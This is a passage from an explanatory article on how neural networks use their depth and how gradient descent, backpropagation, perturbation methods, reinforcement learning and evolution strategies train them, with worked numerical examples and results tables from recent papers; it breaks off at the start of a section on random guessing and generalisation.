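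In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion weights and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion weights and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model would correspond to roughly layer 24 of the large one. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more, smaller steps. If its extra layers had done new kinds of computation, they should have been hard to predict from the smaller model.

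When the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, the models did use more layers for later steps of a calculation, so this isn't a fixed limit of transformers. However, this evidence comes from only a few examples.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to 12 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. One measure was the depth at which layers stop mostly cancelling what is in the residual stream and start reinforcing it. On a test of everyday sentence completion, this change came between 56% and 69% of the way through every model. Models trained to reason at length were no different, and the change didn't come consistently deeper on school or competition maths. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models improve by writing out more steps, not by computing more deeply for each token.

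They admit that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small reasoning model on school maths, two measures placed the change at layers 16 and 23, and a third placed it at layer 1. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* also concludes that models do use depth flexibly, and that easier predictions settle in earlier layers. These findings are compatible, because a model can settle on "the" in an earlier layer than a rare name and still use the same range of layers for an easy problem as for a hard one.

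### Similar layers and removable layers

The residual stream often looks very similar from one layer to the next, but this is weak evidence that many layers do nothing. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) show why in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. Suppose every layer adds a change of the same size in a completely new direction. After 30 layers the stream is the sum of 30 changes, and layer 31 adds one more. The cosine similarity of the stream before and after layer 31, which would be 1 if the two vectors pointed the same way, is √(30/31), or about 0.98, even though the layer's change is entirely new.

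Gahtan and his co-authors summarise how similar a network's states are in one number, which would equal the number of layers if all the states were unrelated. If the layers of a 32-layer network all add unrelated changes, the number is only 2 × 32 / 33, or about 1.94. Fifteen of the 16 language models they measured scored 20–44% below the value for unrelated changes, largely because different layers add correlated changes. The layers therefore overlap to some extent, but a low score doesn't mean the model wastes most of its depth.

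Pruning, which means removing layers to make a model smaller, is a more direct test. Csordás and colleagues report that Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but the same wasn't true for maths. Apparently, a model can lose many layers and still pick the right answer from a list, but it fails at calculations that depend on a chain of intermediate results.

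The damage also depends on which layers are removed. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, removed blocks of neighbouring layers and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Removing three late layers from the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B raised its perplexity from 19.3 to 34.7, and removing three early ones raised it to 4,859. In Amber-7B, however, removing late layers did more damage. Its perplexity rose from 11.0 to 26.9 without two early layers and to 55.7 without two late ones.

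Kim and Lim's main experiment measured what layers compute only in combination. Suppose the residual stream is the single number 1, layer A adds 2, and layer B adds ReLU(x − 2), where x is its input. Layer B then receives 3 and adds 1, whereas without A it would receive 1 and add 0. The joint part is the difference, 1. In general, if g_A and g_B are the changes that the two layers add to a stream h, the joint part is g_B(h + g_A(h)) − g_B(h). For larger groups, Kim and Lim also subtract everything attributable to smaller groups within them.

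They tracked this quantity through the training of seven models. In Pythia-6.9B, the joint part for groups of six layers grew from 0.02 to 1.40 times the size of the last layer's change. Deleting the joint part for groups of three multiplied perplexity by 809, while deleting a random vector of the same size only doubled it. The gap was much smaller in Amber-7B, where the two deletions multiplied perplexity by 1.8 and 1.05, but deleting the joint part raised perplexity more in all seven models and for every group size from two to six.

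These results are evidence against the idea that the layers of a trained transformer just make independent adjustments. They fit the evidence from Llama 3.1 that the first half of the network builds most of the features, since in Pythia-410M the joint computation became concentrated in a band of fairly early layers. However, Kim and Lim measured only groups of neighbouring layers, so they couldn't detect combinations of layers that are far apart.

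## Is gradient descent a kind of trial and error?

Training produced all the features described so far, from edge filters to car detectors. Some well-informed writers describe it as trial and error. Cotra defines machine learning as a set of techniques for finding an algorithm "through trial-and-error" instead of writing it by hand. Cotra's first example is noughts and crosses, where a computer could list every possible strategy, play them all against each other and pick the one that wins most often. In a companion post, Cotra writes that training a neural network "involves a lot of trial-and-error".

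Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, use the same phrase in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a simple optimiser "tweaking a hundred billion numbers by trial and error". Their point is that engineers get an AI that mostly works without having chosen how it works.

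Cotra uses "trial and error" very broadly. The definition even covers fitting a straight line to data, although Cotra notes that a computer can calculate the best line directly, without searching. Cotra describes neural networks more precisely. The simplest way to improve a network would be to test some small random changes and pick the best, but with billions of weights this takes too much computation. SGD instead calculates the most helpful small change, which Cotra compares to trying every direction at once.

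### Three ways to set two weights

A network with two weights can show the difference. It has one input x, one hidden neuron and one output, f = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x). The output should be 1 when x is 1, and the loss is ½(f − 1)². Both weights start at 0.5, so the hidden activation is 0.5, the output is 0.25 and the loss is ½ × 0.75², about 0.281.

Guess and check draws a new pair of weights each time, regardless of the starting weights. If each weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, about one pair in 23 brings the loss down to 0.139 or less, so the method is quite practical for two weights. But García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, point out that random search doesn't use the results of earlier tries, and they call it ineffective when there are many numbers to set.

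A perturbation method changes all the current weights slightly at random. Suppose it adds 0.1 to w₁ and subtracts 0.05 from w₂. The output becomes 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 and the loss falls to 0.266. The opposite change gives an output of 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 and raises the loss to 0.304. People often picture training as the version of this method that keeps the first change and discards the second.

Another version, weight perturbation, also learns from the failures. If a random change lowers the loss, the weights move in that direction, and if it raises the loss, they move the opposite way, by an amount proportional to the difference in loss (Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer, 2022, *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*). For small changes, the average move points in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, although any single move may point in quite a different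 direction.

Gradient descent doesn't try any changes, because backpropagation supplies the direction.

### Backpropagation, one step at a time

Backpropagation finds a slope for each quantity in the network, meaning how much the loss would change per unit of a tiny increase in that quantity. In the two-weight network, it works like this:

1. Run the network forwards and store the results: a hidden activation of 0.5 and an output of 0.25.
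2. Find the slope for the output. For the loss ½(f − 1)², this is f − 1, or −0.75.
3. Find the slope for w₂. The output is w₂ times the hidden activation, so the slope is −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375.
4. Find the slope for the hidden activation. The output is also the hidden activation times w₂, so this slope is −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375 as well.
5. Find the slope for w₁. ReLU leaves a positive total unchanged and the input is 1, so the slope is −0.375 × 1 × 1 = −0.375.

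The gradient is the pair of slopes for the weights, (−0.375, −0.375). Both are negative, so increasing either weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.5, each weight rises by 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875, to 0.6875. The output becomes 0.473 and the loss falls from 0.281 to 0.139. Two more such steps bring the loss to about 0.001.

The computer makes each change without testing it first. Based on the slopes, the first step should bring the loss to 0.141, close to the actual 0.139. But this prediction is reliable only for small steps. A step size of 4 would take both weights to 2 and the output to 4, and the loss would jump to 4.5. A method that keeps only changes that lower the loss would reject this step. Plain gradient descent keeps it and calculates the next gradient from the new weights.

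One backward pass is enough for all the weights because their slopes share most of the calculation. Suppose the hidden neuron had a second input with a value of 2 and a weight of 0. The forward results would be the same, and the slope for the new weight would be −0.375 × 2 = −0.75. This takes only one more multiplication because the computer already found in step 4 how the loss depends on the neuron. If a neuron has a thousand inputs, the computer uses the same number to find the slopes for all thousand weights. It also reuses results between layers, finding the slope for a neuron in an early layer by combining the slopes it has already found for the neurons that receive that neuron's output.

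*Scaling Forward Gradient with Local Losses* (Ren, Kornblith and colleagues, 2022) compares backpropagation with a method that carries slopes forwards from the input to the output. Each forward pass gives the exact slope of the loss in a single direction. In the two-weight network, the direction "raise w₁ only" gives −0.375, and finding the slope for w₂ takes another pass. The direction "raise w₁ and lower w₂ equally" gives 0, although the loss could still fall a long way in other directions. Finding the slope for each of a million weights would take a million forward passes. Backpropagation avoids this by starting from the loss, which is a single number however many weights there are.

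In a fully connected layer, the forward pass multiplies each weight by one activation. The backward pass uses two multiplications per weight, one to pass slopes to the layer below and another to find the slope for the weight itself. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and a whole training step takes about as much as three forward passes.

Backpropagation also requires the computer to store the activations from the forward pass or recalculate them, and to find a slope for every operation in the network. Hübotter, Thill and colleagues note in *An Educated Guess* (2026) that this suits ordinary computers but not some experimental chips, or networks that contain operations without a usable slope. Perturbation methods need only forward passes, which is one reason researchers continue to develop them.

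### The cost of a random direction

Hübotter and colleagues also give a formula for the error in a gradient estimated from random changes to the weights. They call one perturbed run and its loss a probe. Suppose a network has m weights, and each probe changes every weight by a random amount drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). An estimate averaged over n probes has an expected squared error of (m + 1)/n times the squared length of the true gradient, ignoring a small extra error that shrinks as the changes get smaller.

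The formula is easiest to derive by choosing axes so that the whole gradient, with length G, lies along the first one. A probe is then a list of random numbers u₁, u₂, …, uₘ, each with an average of 0 and an average square of 1. Only movement along the first axis affects the loss, so the measured slope is G · u₁. The estimate multiplies this slope by the whole list:

- Along the first axis, the estimate is G · u₁². This is G on average, but it varies, and its expected squared error is 2G².
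- Along each of the other m − 1 axes, the estimate is G · u₁ times another random number. The correct value is 0, and the expected squared error is G².

The total is (m − 1 + 2)G², or (m + 1)G². Averaging n independent probes divides it by n.

With one probe, the squared error is three times the squared gradient for two weights and about a billion times for one billion weights. In the larger case, the error is typically about 31,600 times as long as the gradient. Averaging a billion probes would make the error about as long as the gradient, and reducing it to a tenth of that length would take 100 billion. Each probe requires a forward pass, while backpropagation finds the exact gradient on the same examples with about as much computation as two additional forward passes.

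Gradient descent and weight perturbation both move the weights a little at a time, and on average they move them in the same direction. The main reason not to call gradient descent trial and error is that one random trial gives very little information about a billion weights, because it returns a single number that depends on all of them at once.

The formula doesn't mean that training by perturbation always takes a billion times as long, because the computer can take very small steps based on poor estimates and let the errors cancel out over time. The slowdown depends on the network and the task, so researchers have to measure it in experiments.

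### Learning to read digits by perturbation

MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, is a common first test. Züge and colleagues used a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and 10 outputs, with 79,510 weights and biases in total. According to the formula, estimating this network's gradient from one probe gives an error about 280 times as long as the gradient itself.

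The network learned anyway, though less well than with backpropagation. Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, quotes published test accuracies of 92.3% for weight perturbation and 97.7% for SGD, both after 50,000 updates with batches of 1,000 images. When each update used a single image, weight perturbation reached only about 69%. Large batches were important because testing the same random change on more images better shows whether it helps with the whole task.

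Inoue compared the two methods over much shorter and much longer training. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Experiment | Training | Weight perturbation | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Züge and colleagues, one hidden layer | 50,000 updates | 92.3% | 97.7% |
| Inoue, one hidden layer | 10 epochs | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| Inoue, one hidden layer | 450,000 updates | About 97% | 97.5–98%, reached early |
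| Inoue, five hidden layers | 10 epochs | 73.1% | Not reported |

Weight perturbation eventually nearly matched backpropagation's accuracy, so its lower accuracy in short runs wasn't a fixed limit. But this took 450,000 updates, or 30,000 epochs with batches of 4,000 images. The table gives backpropagation's early result because its accuracy peaked early and fell to about 94% when Inoue continued training.

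Deeper networks were harder to train. With five hidden layers and batches of 4,000, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. With batches of 10,000, it reached about 93%. Smaller steps, or averaging several random changes before each update, also made training more stable, but the deeper networks never matched backpropagation.

These experiments come from Inoue's 2023 master's thesis, which predates the paper, and the figure of about 97% is read from the thesis's training curves. The slow approach to backpropagation's accuracy is still what we would expect from the theory. Inoue also proves that weight perturbation can follow a given run of gradient descent as closely as desired, if the loss is smooth enough, the random changes are small enough and each step averages enough of them. This supports Cotra's comparison with trying every direction at once, because gradient descent does what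 weight perturbation would do with unlimited trials per step.

### Perturbing neurons instead of weights

Perturbing neurons instead of weights should help if the problem is the number of things to perturb, since the MNIST network has 79,510 weights but only 110 hidden and output neurons. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad, 2023) describes this method. The computer runs the network once normally and once with a little random noise added to each neuron's total, before the nonlinear function. If the noise lowered the loss, the computer changes the weights so that each neuron's total moves in the direction of its noise. If the loss rose, it does the opposite.

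The computer multiplies the desired change in a neuron's total by each of the neuron's inputs to get the change in the corresponding weight. Backpropagation ends with the same multiplication for each weight. So node perturbation uses trial and error only to estimate how the loss depends on each neuron, and the computer calculates the weight changes from that estimate.

In theory, node perturbation learns much faster than weight perturbation. Züge and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of a single layer of M linear neurons, each with N random inputs. At best, weight perturbation learned about N × M times more slowly than exact gradient descent, and node perturbation only about M times more slowly.

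On MNIST, which method did better depended on the batch size. Node perturbation reached about 86% at every size, which was much better than weight perturbation when each update used a single image, but worse with large batches. This is partly because node perturbation used new noise for every image but received only one loss for the whole batch. With 1,000 images, it used 110 × 1,000 = 110,000 random numbers, more than the number of weights. This can't be the full explanation, because weight perturbation also did better with batches of 100, where node perturbation used only 11,000. Züge and his co-authors suggest that node perturbation works less well with several layers and nonlinear functions, and it did improve when they removed the hidden layer.

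Dalm and colleagues report that Hiratani and colleagues found that node perturbation needed 100 to 1,000 times as many training cycles as backpropagation, and that its weights often grew out of control. The version developed by Dalm and colleagues measures how much each neuron's total changed between the two runs, including the effects of noise in earlier layers. It also removes correlations between the inputs to each layer, making it easier to tell which input was responsible for a change in the loss. These changes made learning much faster and brought accuracy close to that of backpropagation in some tests. The method takes about as many operations per step as backpropagation, since a second forward pass replaces the backward one.

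Hübotter and colleagues improved the guesses in another way. If a pixel is black (0) in every image of a batch, randomly changing its weight is useless because it can't affect the loss. More generally, a layer's inputs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the researchers concentrated the random weight changes on the directions in which the inputs were strongest. This is still trial and error, but it uses the forward pass to rule out many useless guesses. One version beat ordinary weight perturbation by 3.5 to 15 percentage points in every setting they tried.

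### Does the cost keep growing with size?

Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, tested whether an inaccurate gradient makes large networks slow to train. They built convolutional networks of different widths, each with nine trainable layers. The largest had more than a million weights. The task was to classify small pictures of clothing into ten categories.

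They first measured how many random changes it took to estimate the gradient's direction accurately. For weight perturbation, this number grew in proportion to the number of weights, as the formula predicts. Then they trained the networks, updating the weights after every random change without averaging. The number of changes needed to reach 80% accuracy varied by less than a factor of ten, although the largest network had over a thousand times as many weights as the smallest.

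The two results are compatible because a network can learn from steps that are only roughly downhill, and a larger network usually has more ways to solve the same task. The difficulty of the task mattered more. Training was much quicker with fewer categories of clothing, although estimating the gradient took as long as before. In one of the networks, both kinds of perturbation eventually matched backpropagation's final accuracy of 91.6%.

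Node perturbation reached 80% only about twice as fast as weight perturbation in most of the networks. Convolution is probably part of the reason, since it applies a few weights at many positions. In one of the larger networks, the first layer had 37,632 activations to perturb but only 480 weights.

Oripov and colleagues have shown that the billion-fold figure is a poor guide to training time, but backpropagation was still the fastest method in their simulations, and 80% is a modest target for this task. They are mainly interested in special hardware that can't easily run backpropagation but could test a million random changes per second. At that speed, a billion changes would take about 16 minutes.

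### What is right in the phrase

Gradient descent learns from errors, since every correction depends on how wrong the network's answers were. If a "trial" is an attempt at an answer, training a large network involves an enormous number of trials. The popular picture is wrong to treat the corrections as guesses too, because gradient descent calculates them.

Training is also partly random, because SGD uses a random sample of the data at each step. García Fernández and colleagues describe the resulting gradient as right on average and say it takes much less computation than the full one. Suppose the two-weight network had a second training example with the same input but a target of 0, perhaps because someone had mislabelled it. At the starting weights, the slope for each weight is −0.375 on the first example and 0.125 on the second, which average to −0.125 in the full gradient. A step that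 uses only the second example lowers both weights and makes the overall loss worse. But only the choice of examples is random, and the computer calculates every slope for those examples exactly.

Yudkowsky and Soares are also right that nobody chooses the mechanism that training produces. Even in the network with two weights, any two positive numbers whose product is 1 give zero loss on the original example. Starting from 0.5 and 0.5, gradient descent moves toward 1 and 1, but a different start can lead to another pair. The person who set up the training chose the example and the loss, but not the final weights.

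In a larger network, possible solutions can behave very differently on new examples. In the companion post, Cotra imagines training a network to recognise invented objects called "thneebs", which all have the same shape and are all red in the training images. A person would probably go by shape, but Cotra reports that networks usually go by colour, so this one would accept a red object of the wrong shape. Calculating each step exactly doesn't prevent this, because both rules give the correct answer on every training image and so have the same loss.

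## Where does real trial and error train networks well?

Backpropagation needs a slope for every step between the weights and the loss. A program that marks the answer to a maths problem as right or wrong doesn't provide one, because a slightly different answer usually gets the same mark. Developers can still train a network on such marks by trying different answers and seeing which ones score well. With language models, they usually do this in post-training, the shorter training for particular tasks or behaviour that follows pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which gradient descent on broad data improves the model's predictions of the next token.

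### Reinforcement learning tries outputs

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of reinforcement learning now standard for maths and coding. The model writes an answer one token at a time, choosing each token partly at random. A checking program gives the answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training program then changes the weights to make rewarded answers more likely.

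A popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares them. Suppose the task is to make 950 from the numbers 3, 6, 50 and 100, a puzzle known as Countdown. The model writes four answers, and only 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

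- The correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73.
- Each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

These numbers are called advantages. Backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the probability of each answer, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. This is much like pretraining, except that the model generates the text itself, and each answer's advantage determines whether training raises or lowers its probability, and how strongly.

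GRPO also limits how far one set of answers can move the model. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), training maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A for each answer. A is the advantage, ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the correct answer had a probability of 0.010, raising that probability above 0.012 doesn't increase the quantity any further.

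The model therefore produces answers by trial and error, while backpropagation still calculates the changes to the weights. The method depends on the model sometimes succeeding. If all four answers are wrong, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the question with GRPO. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of solving it in a group of eight.

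Reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers less varied. For example, training might raise a model's success rate on one problem from 50% to 99% and lower it on another from 2% to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average chance of solving a problem rises from 26% to about 50%. With 128 attempts per problem, it falls from about 96% to 50%, because the model can no longer solve the second problem. Hayes and colleagues found this pattern in several Qwen models trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had enough attempts.

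### Evolution strategies try weights

An evolution strategy tests many slightly different copies of a network. It is weight perturbation, described in the previous section, with a whole population of random changes for each update. For copy n, the computer draws a list of random numbers εₙ, one per weight, and measures the reward of the network with weights θ + σεₙ, where σ sets the size of the changes. It then converts the rewards into scores Zₙ with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as GRPO does with answers. With N copies and a step size α, the update is:

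new θ = θ + α × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N) / N

The two-weight network from the previous section shows how this works. Both weights start at 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.281, and the reward is the negative of the loss. Here σ is 0.1 and each random number is either 1 or −1, although real evolution strategies usually draw the numbers from a bell curve.

| Change to w₁ and w₂ | Loss | Score Z |
|---|---|---|
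| +0.1, +0.1 | 0.205 | 1.50 |
| +0.1, −0.1 | 0.289 | −0.10 |
| −0.1, +0.1 | 0.289 | −0.10 |
| −0.1, −0.1 | 0.353 | −1.31 |

The first copy raises both weights. The last copy has a negative score, so the weights move in the opposite direction to its change, which also raises them. The effects of the middle two cancel. For each weight, the average of Z times ε is 0.70, so a step size of 0.1 raises both weights to 0.57 and lowers the loss to 0.228.

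Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this method to change every weight in language models with up to 8 billion weights. They tested only 30 copies per update, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks had often used 10,000 or more. Each copy always chose its most probable next token, so any difference in reward came from the weights. The table shows the percentage of Countdown puzzles solved. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, usually trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward.

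| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Each method was given the same number of scored attempts at the puzzles. Qiu and colleagues argue that the smallest model almost never found a correct answer, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reinforce, but that changing the model's weights could produce a copy that found one.

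But a later comparison gave different results for reinforcement learning. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) reported that PPO brought the same small Qwen model to 14.8%, almost level with the evolution strategy's 14.9%. For the Llama model, they got 10.0% with GRPO, far below the 51.3% that Qiu and colleagues had measured. Gan worked on both studies. The settings may explain much of the difference, since Qiu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made little progress unless they chose its settings precisely. They searched for good reinforcement learning settings for each model but used a single set for every evolution run.

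Other researchers have asked what models lose during this training. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that Qiu and colleagues relied mostly on one dataset and didn't thoroughly check whether models deteriorated as training continued. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings, and attributed the earlier forgetting to overfitting the training set. It also found that evolution strategies preserved a wider range of solutions than GRPO. Hayes and colleagues, from the same laboratory as several of Qiu's co-authors, also found this. On GSM8K, the evolution strategy usually caught up with reinforcement learning at two attempts per problem and did better with more.

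It is surprising that 30 copies are enough, because by the formula in the previous section, 30 random changes to 7 billion weights give an estimate whose error is about 15,000 times as long as the gradient. Qiu and colleagues suggest that post-training may depend on only a small number of directions in the space of weights. If so, most of the error lies in directions that hardly affect the task, and the useful part of the estimate can build up over many updates.

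### Pretraining with a million copies

A larger population gives a better estimate, but testing each copy separately is slow. A layer's weights form a table, or matrix, and an ordinary evolution strategy draws a new random number for every entry. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reduced the computation needed with a method called EGGROLL. In its simplest form, it draws one random number for each row and one for each column, then multiplies an entry's row and column numbers to get the change to that entry. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights then needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million.

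The method saves computation because a graphics chip can multiply the inputs of all the copies by the same original matrix, then add a small correction for each copy. For models with billions of weights, this made training with large populations about a hundred times faster. The sum of many copies' changes isn't limited to the very restricted pattern that each change has on its own.

Most of the team's experiments with language models start from pretrained weights, but in one they trained a network from scratch to predict the next character of text. The network was recurrent, meaning it read text piece by piece and carried a running state forward. All its weights were 8-bit integers, and its only nonlinear operation was clipping numbers that went out of range. Backpropagation doesn't suit such a network well, but an evolution strategy only needs to run it and score the result.

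With a population of 1,048,576, the network reached 3.40 bits per byte on test text. Bits per byte is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. A transformer trained by backpropagation with SGD reached 3.58. Both networks had six layers of width 256 and trained on 16 sequences per step. But they had different architectures, and the transformer used 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the result doesn't show that evolution trains the same network better than backpropagation does. Training with the largest population also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training the transformer.

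With a population of only two copies per update, the network did much worse on the same amount of data. One random change gives very little information about so many weights. The error in the estimated gradient shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies, so a million copies give an error about 700 times smaller than two do.

In post-training, EGGROLL was competitive with GRPO. On Countdown, a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion weights scored 35% when trained with EGGROLL and 23% when trained with GRPO on the same hardware for the same time. The recurrent design helped because it left EGGROLL enough memory to generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. With Qwen transformers, the two methods performed similarly.

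### Random guesses near pretrained weights

Evolution strategies improve the weights over many updates. Gan and Isola tried something simpler, making random changes to a pretrained model and keeping the best results. They used solution density to measure how often such a change improves the model by a given margin. If s(θ) is the model's score on a task and ε is a random change to all its weights, the density for a margin m is the probability that s(θ + ε) is at least s(θ) + m. If 50 of 1,000 changed copies beat the original by at least five percentage points, the density for that margin is about 5%.

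Gan and Isola made 500 randomly altered copies of each of several Qwen 2.5 models. The share of copies that matched or beat the original rose with model size. On GSM8K, it rose from zero for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, it rose from 8% to 60%. Copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others, so the researchers call them experts and describe the region around a large model's weights as a "thicket" of experts.

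Their training method, RandOpt, has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the pretrained model, usually 5,000, each with a different random change to its weights.
2. Score every copy on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the K best copies, usually 50.
4. Give each new question to all K copies and choose the most common answer.

The method never uses the results of earlier trials to update the weights, so all the copies can run at the same time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights that had already gone through some post-training. All the training methods used the same amount of computation.

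| Task | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| Olympiad maths | 28.7 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 33.1 | 35.4 |
| Programming | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.1 |
| Putting a story in order | 64.0 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 64.5 |
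| Classifying chemical reactions | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 |

RandOpt did best on five of the seven tasks, but it had 50 answers to vote on for each question, while the other methods had one. When Gan and Isola gave the evolution strategy 50 votes as well, it beat RandOpt on GSM8K with all six models they tested. They present RandOpt as a way to study pretrained models, and don't argue that it is a better training method.

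They also found that much of the improvement was superficial. On GSM8K, a strict marking program rejects correct answers that aren't in the required format. RandOpt raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights to 86.7%. Of that gain, 19.0 percentage points came from questions the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

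### Are there really experts nearby?

The vote makes it hard to tell how good the individual guesses are. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) ran RandOpt with 1,000 guesses on the Qwen model with 3 billion weights. On Countdown, the original model solved 15.5% of the test puzzles and the best single copy solved 18.9%, but a vote among the best 20 reached 50.1%. For a smaller Qwen model on MATH-500, the best copy averaged 39.8% against the original's 41.0%, even though it had scored higher on the examples used to select it. Among enough copies tested on 200 examples, some will score well by luck.

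Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains and then tried to get them without changing any weights. In this experiment, the model always chose the next token with the highest score. For each member of the population, the researchers added a fixed random number to each token's score, so that each member slightly preferred different words. They then selected the best members and took a vote, as in RandOpt.

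With 1,000 guesses, this method raised OLMo 3's score on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, while changing the weights raised it to 74.7%. With 5,000 guesses, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each scored higher in three of the other six. Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied answers, selection and voting can produce most of the gains. For strong models, even selection was often unnecessary. Voting on ordinary random answers from the unchanged OLMo model reached 92.1% on Countdown, whereas Gan and Isola had reported 66.8% for the same method.

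These results don't rule out real experts near the original weights. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested for them more directly by scoring copies individually on new questions. For each of 18 language models, they made 300 random changes to the weights at several sizes and kept the 20 copies that did best on a selection set. On GSM8K, 12 of the 18 models had selected copies that still beat the original. On average, only about a fifth of the selected copies kept their advantage. So better models exist near many pretrained ones, but a good score on the selection set doesn't reliably identify them.

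### Why pretraining helps

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a much simpler network that predicts how a curve continues. They made 1,000 copies with randomly changed weights and looked for ones that could continue a straight line. Without pretraining, small changes had almost no effect on the predictions, and larger ones produced varied continuations but no good ones. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other curves, small changes produced a range of plausible continuations, some of which followed the line well. After pretraining on lines alone, the original network was already nearly perfect, so random changes couldn't improve it.

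The same condition holds for language models. When Gan and Isola started from random weights, RandOpt's accuracy on Countdown stayed near zero at every model size. RandOpt also failed to improve GPT-2, a small pretrained model with about 0.1 billion weights. Gains became large only in pretrained models with about 1.5 billion weights or more.

Gröger and colleagues provide evidence of when the necessary abilities form. They used gradient descent to learn one vector per layer, which they added to the model's activations for every input. Across 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. Because the vectors don't change with the question, the original model must still distinguish between questions. They then repeated the test on versions of OLMo 2 saved during its training. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the vectors already raised text classification accuracy from 57%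 to 86%. On science questions, the model with the vectors did no better than always giving the most common answer until it had trained on 105 billion tokens.

Similarly, reinforcement learning can make good answers more common only if the model already produces them sometimes. In all three methods, the trials usually begin after gradient descent has brought the model close to weights or answers that solve the task.

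Trial and error can work without pretraining. Sarkar and colleagues also trained three-layer networks from scratch on 16 games and simulated control tasks, as they did their integer language model. But training that small language model took up to a million copies per update, while Qiu and colleagues improved pretrained models with billions of weights using 30 copies per update.

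## Would random guessing find networks that generalise as well?

Guess and check, which draws complete sets of weights at random until one fits the training data, is much too slow to train a useful network. But we can still ask how well a network found this way would perform on new examples. If it did as well as one trained by gradient descent, gradient descent would just be a fast way of finding solutions, and the ability to generalise would come from the network's design and the data. If it did worse, gradient descent would also be favouring solutions that generalise better, among those that fit the training data.

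### How long guessing takes

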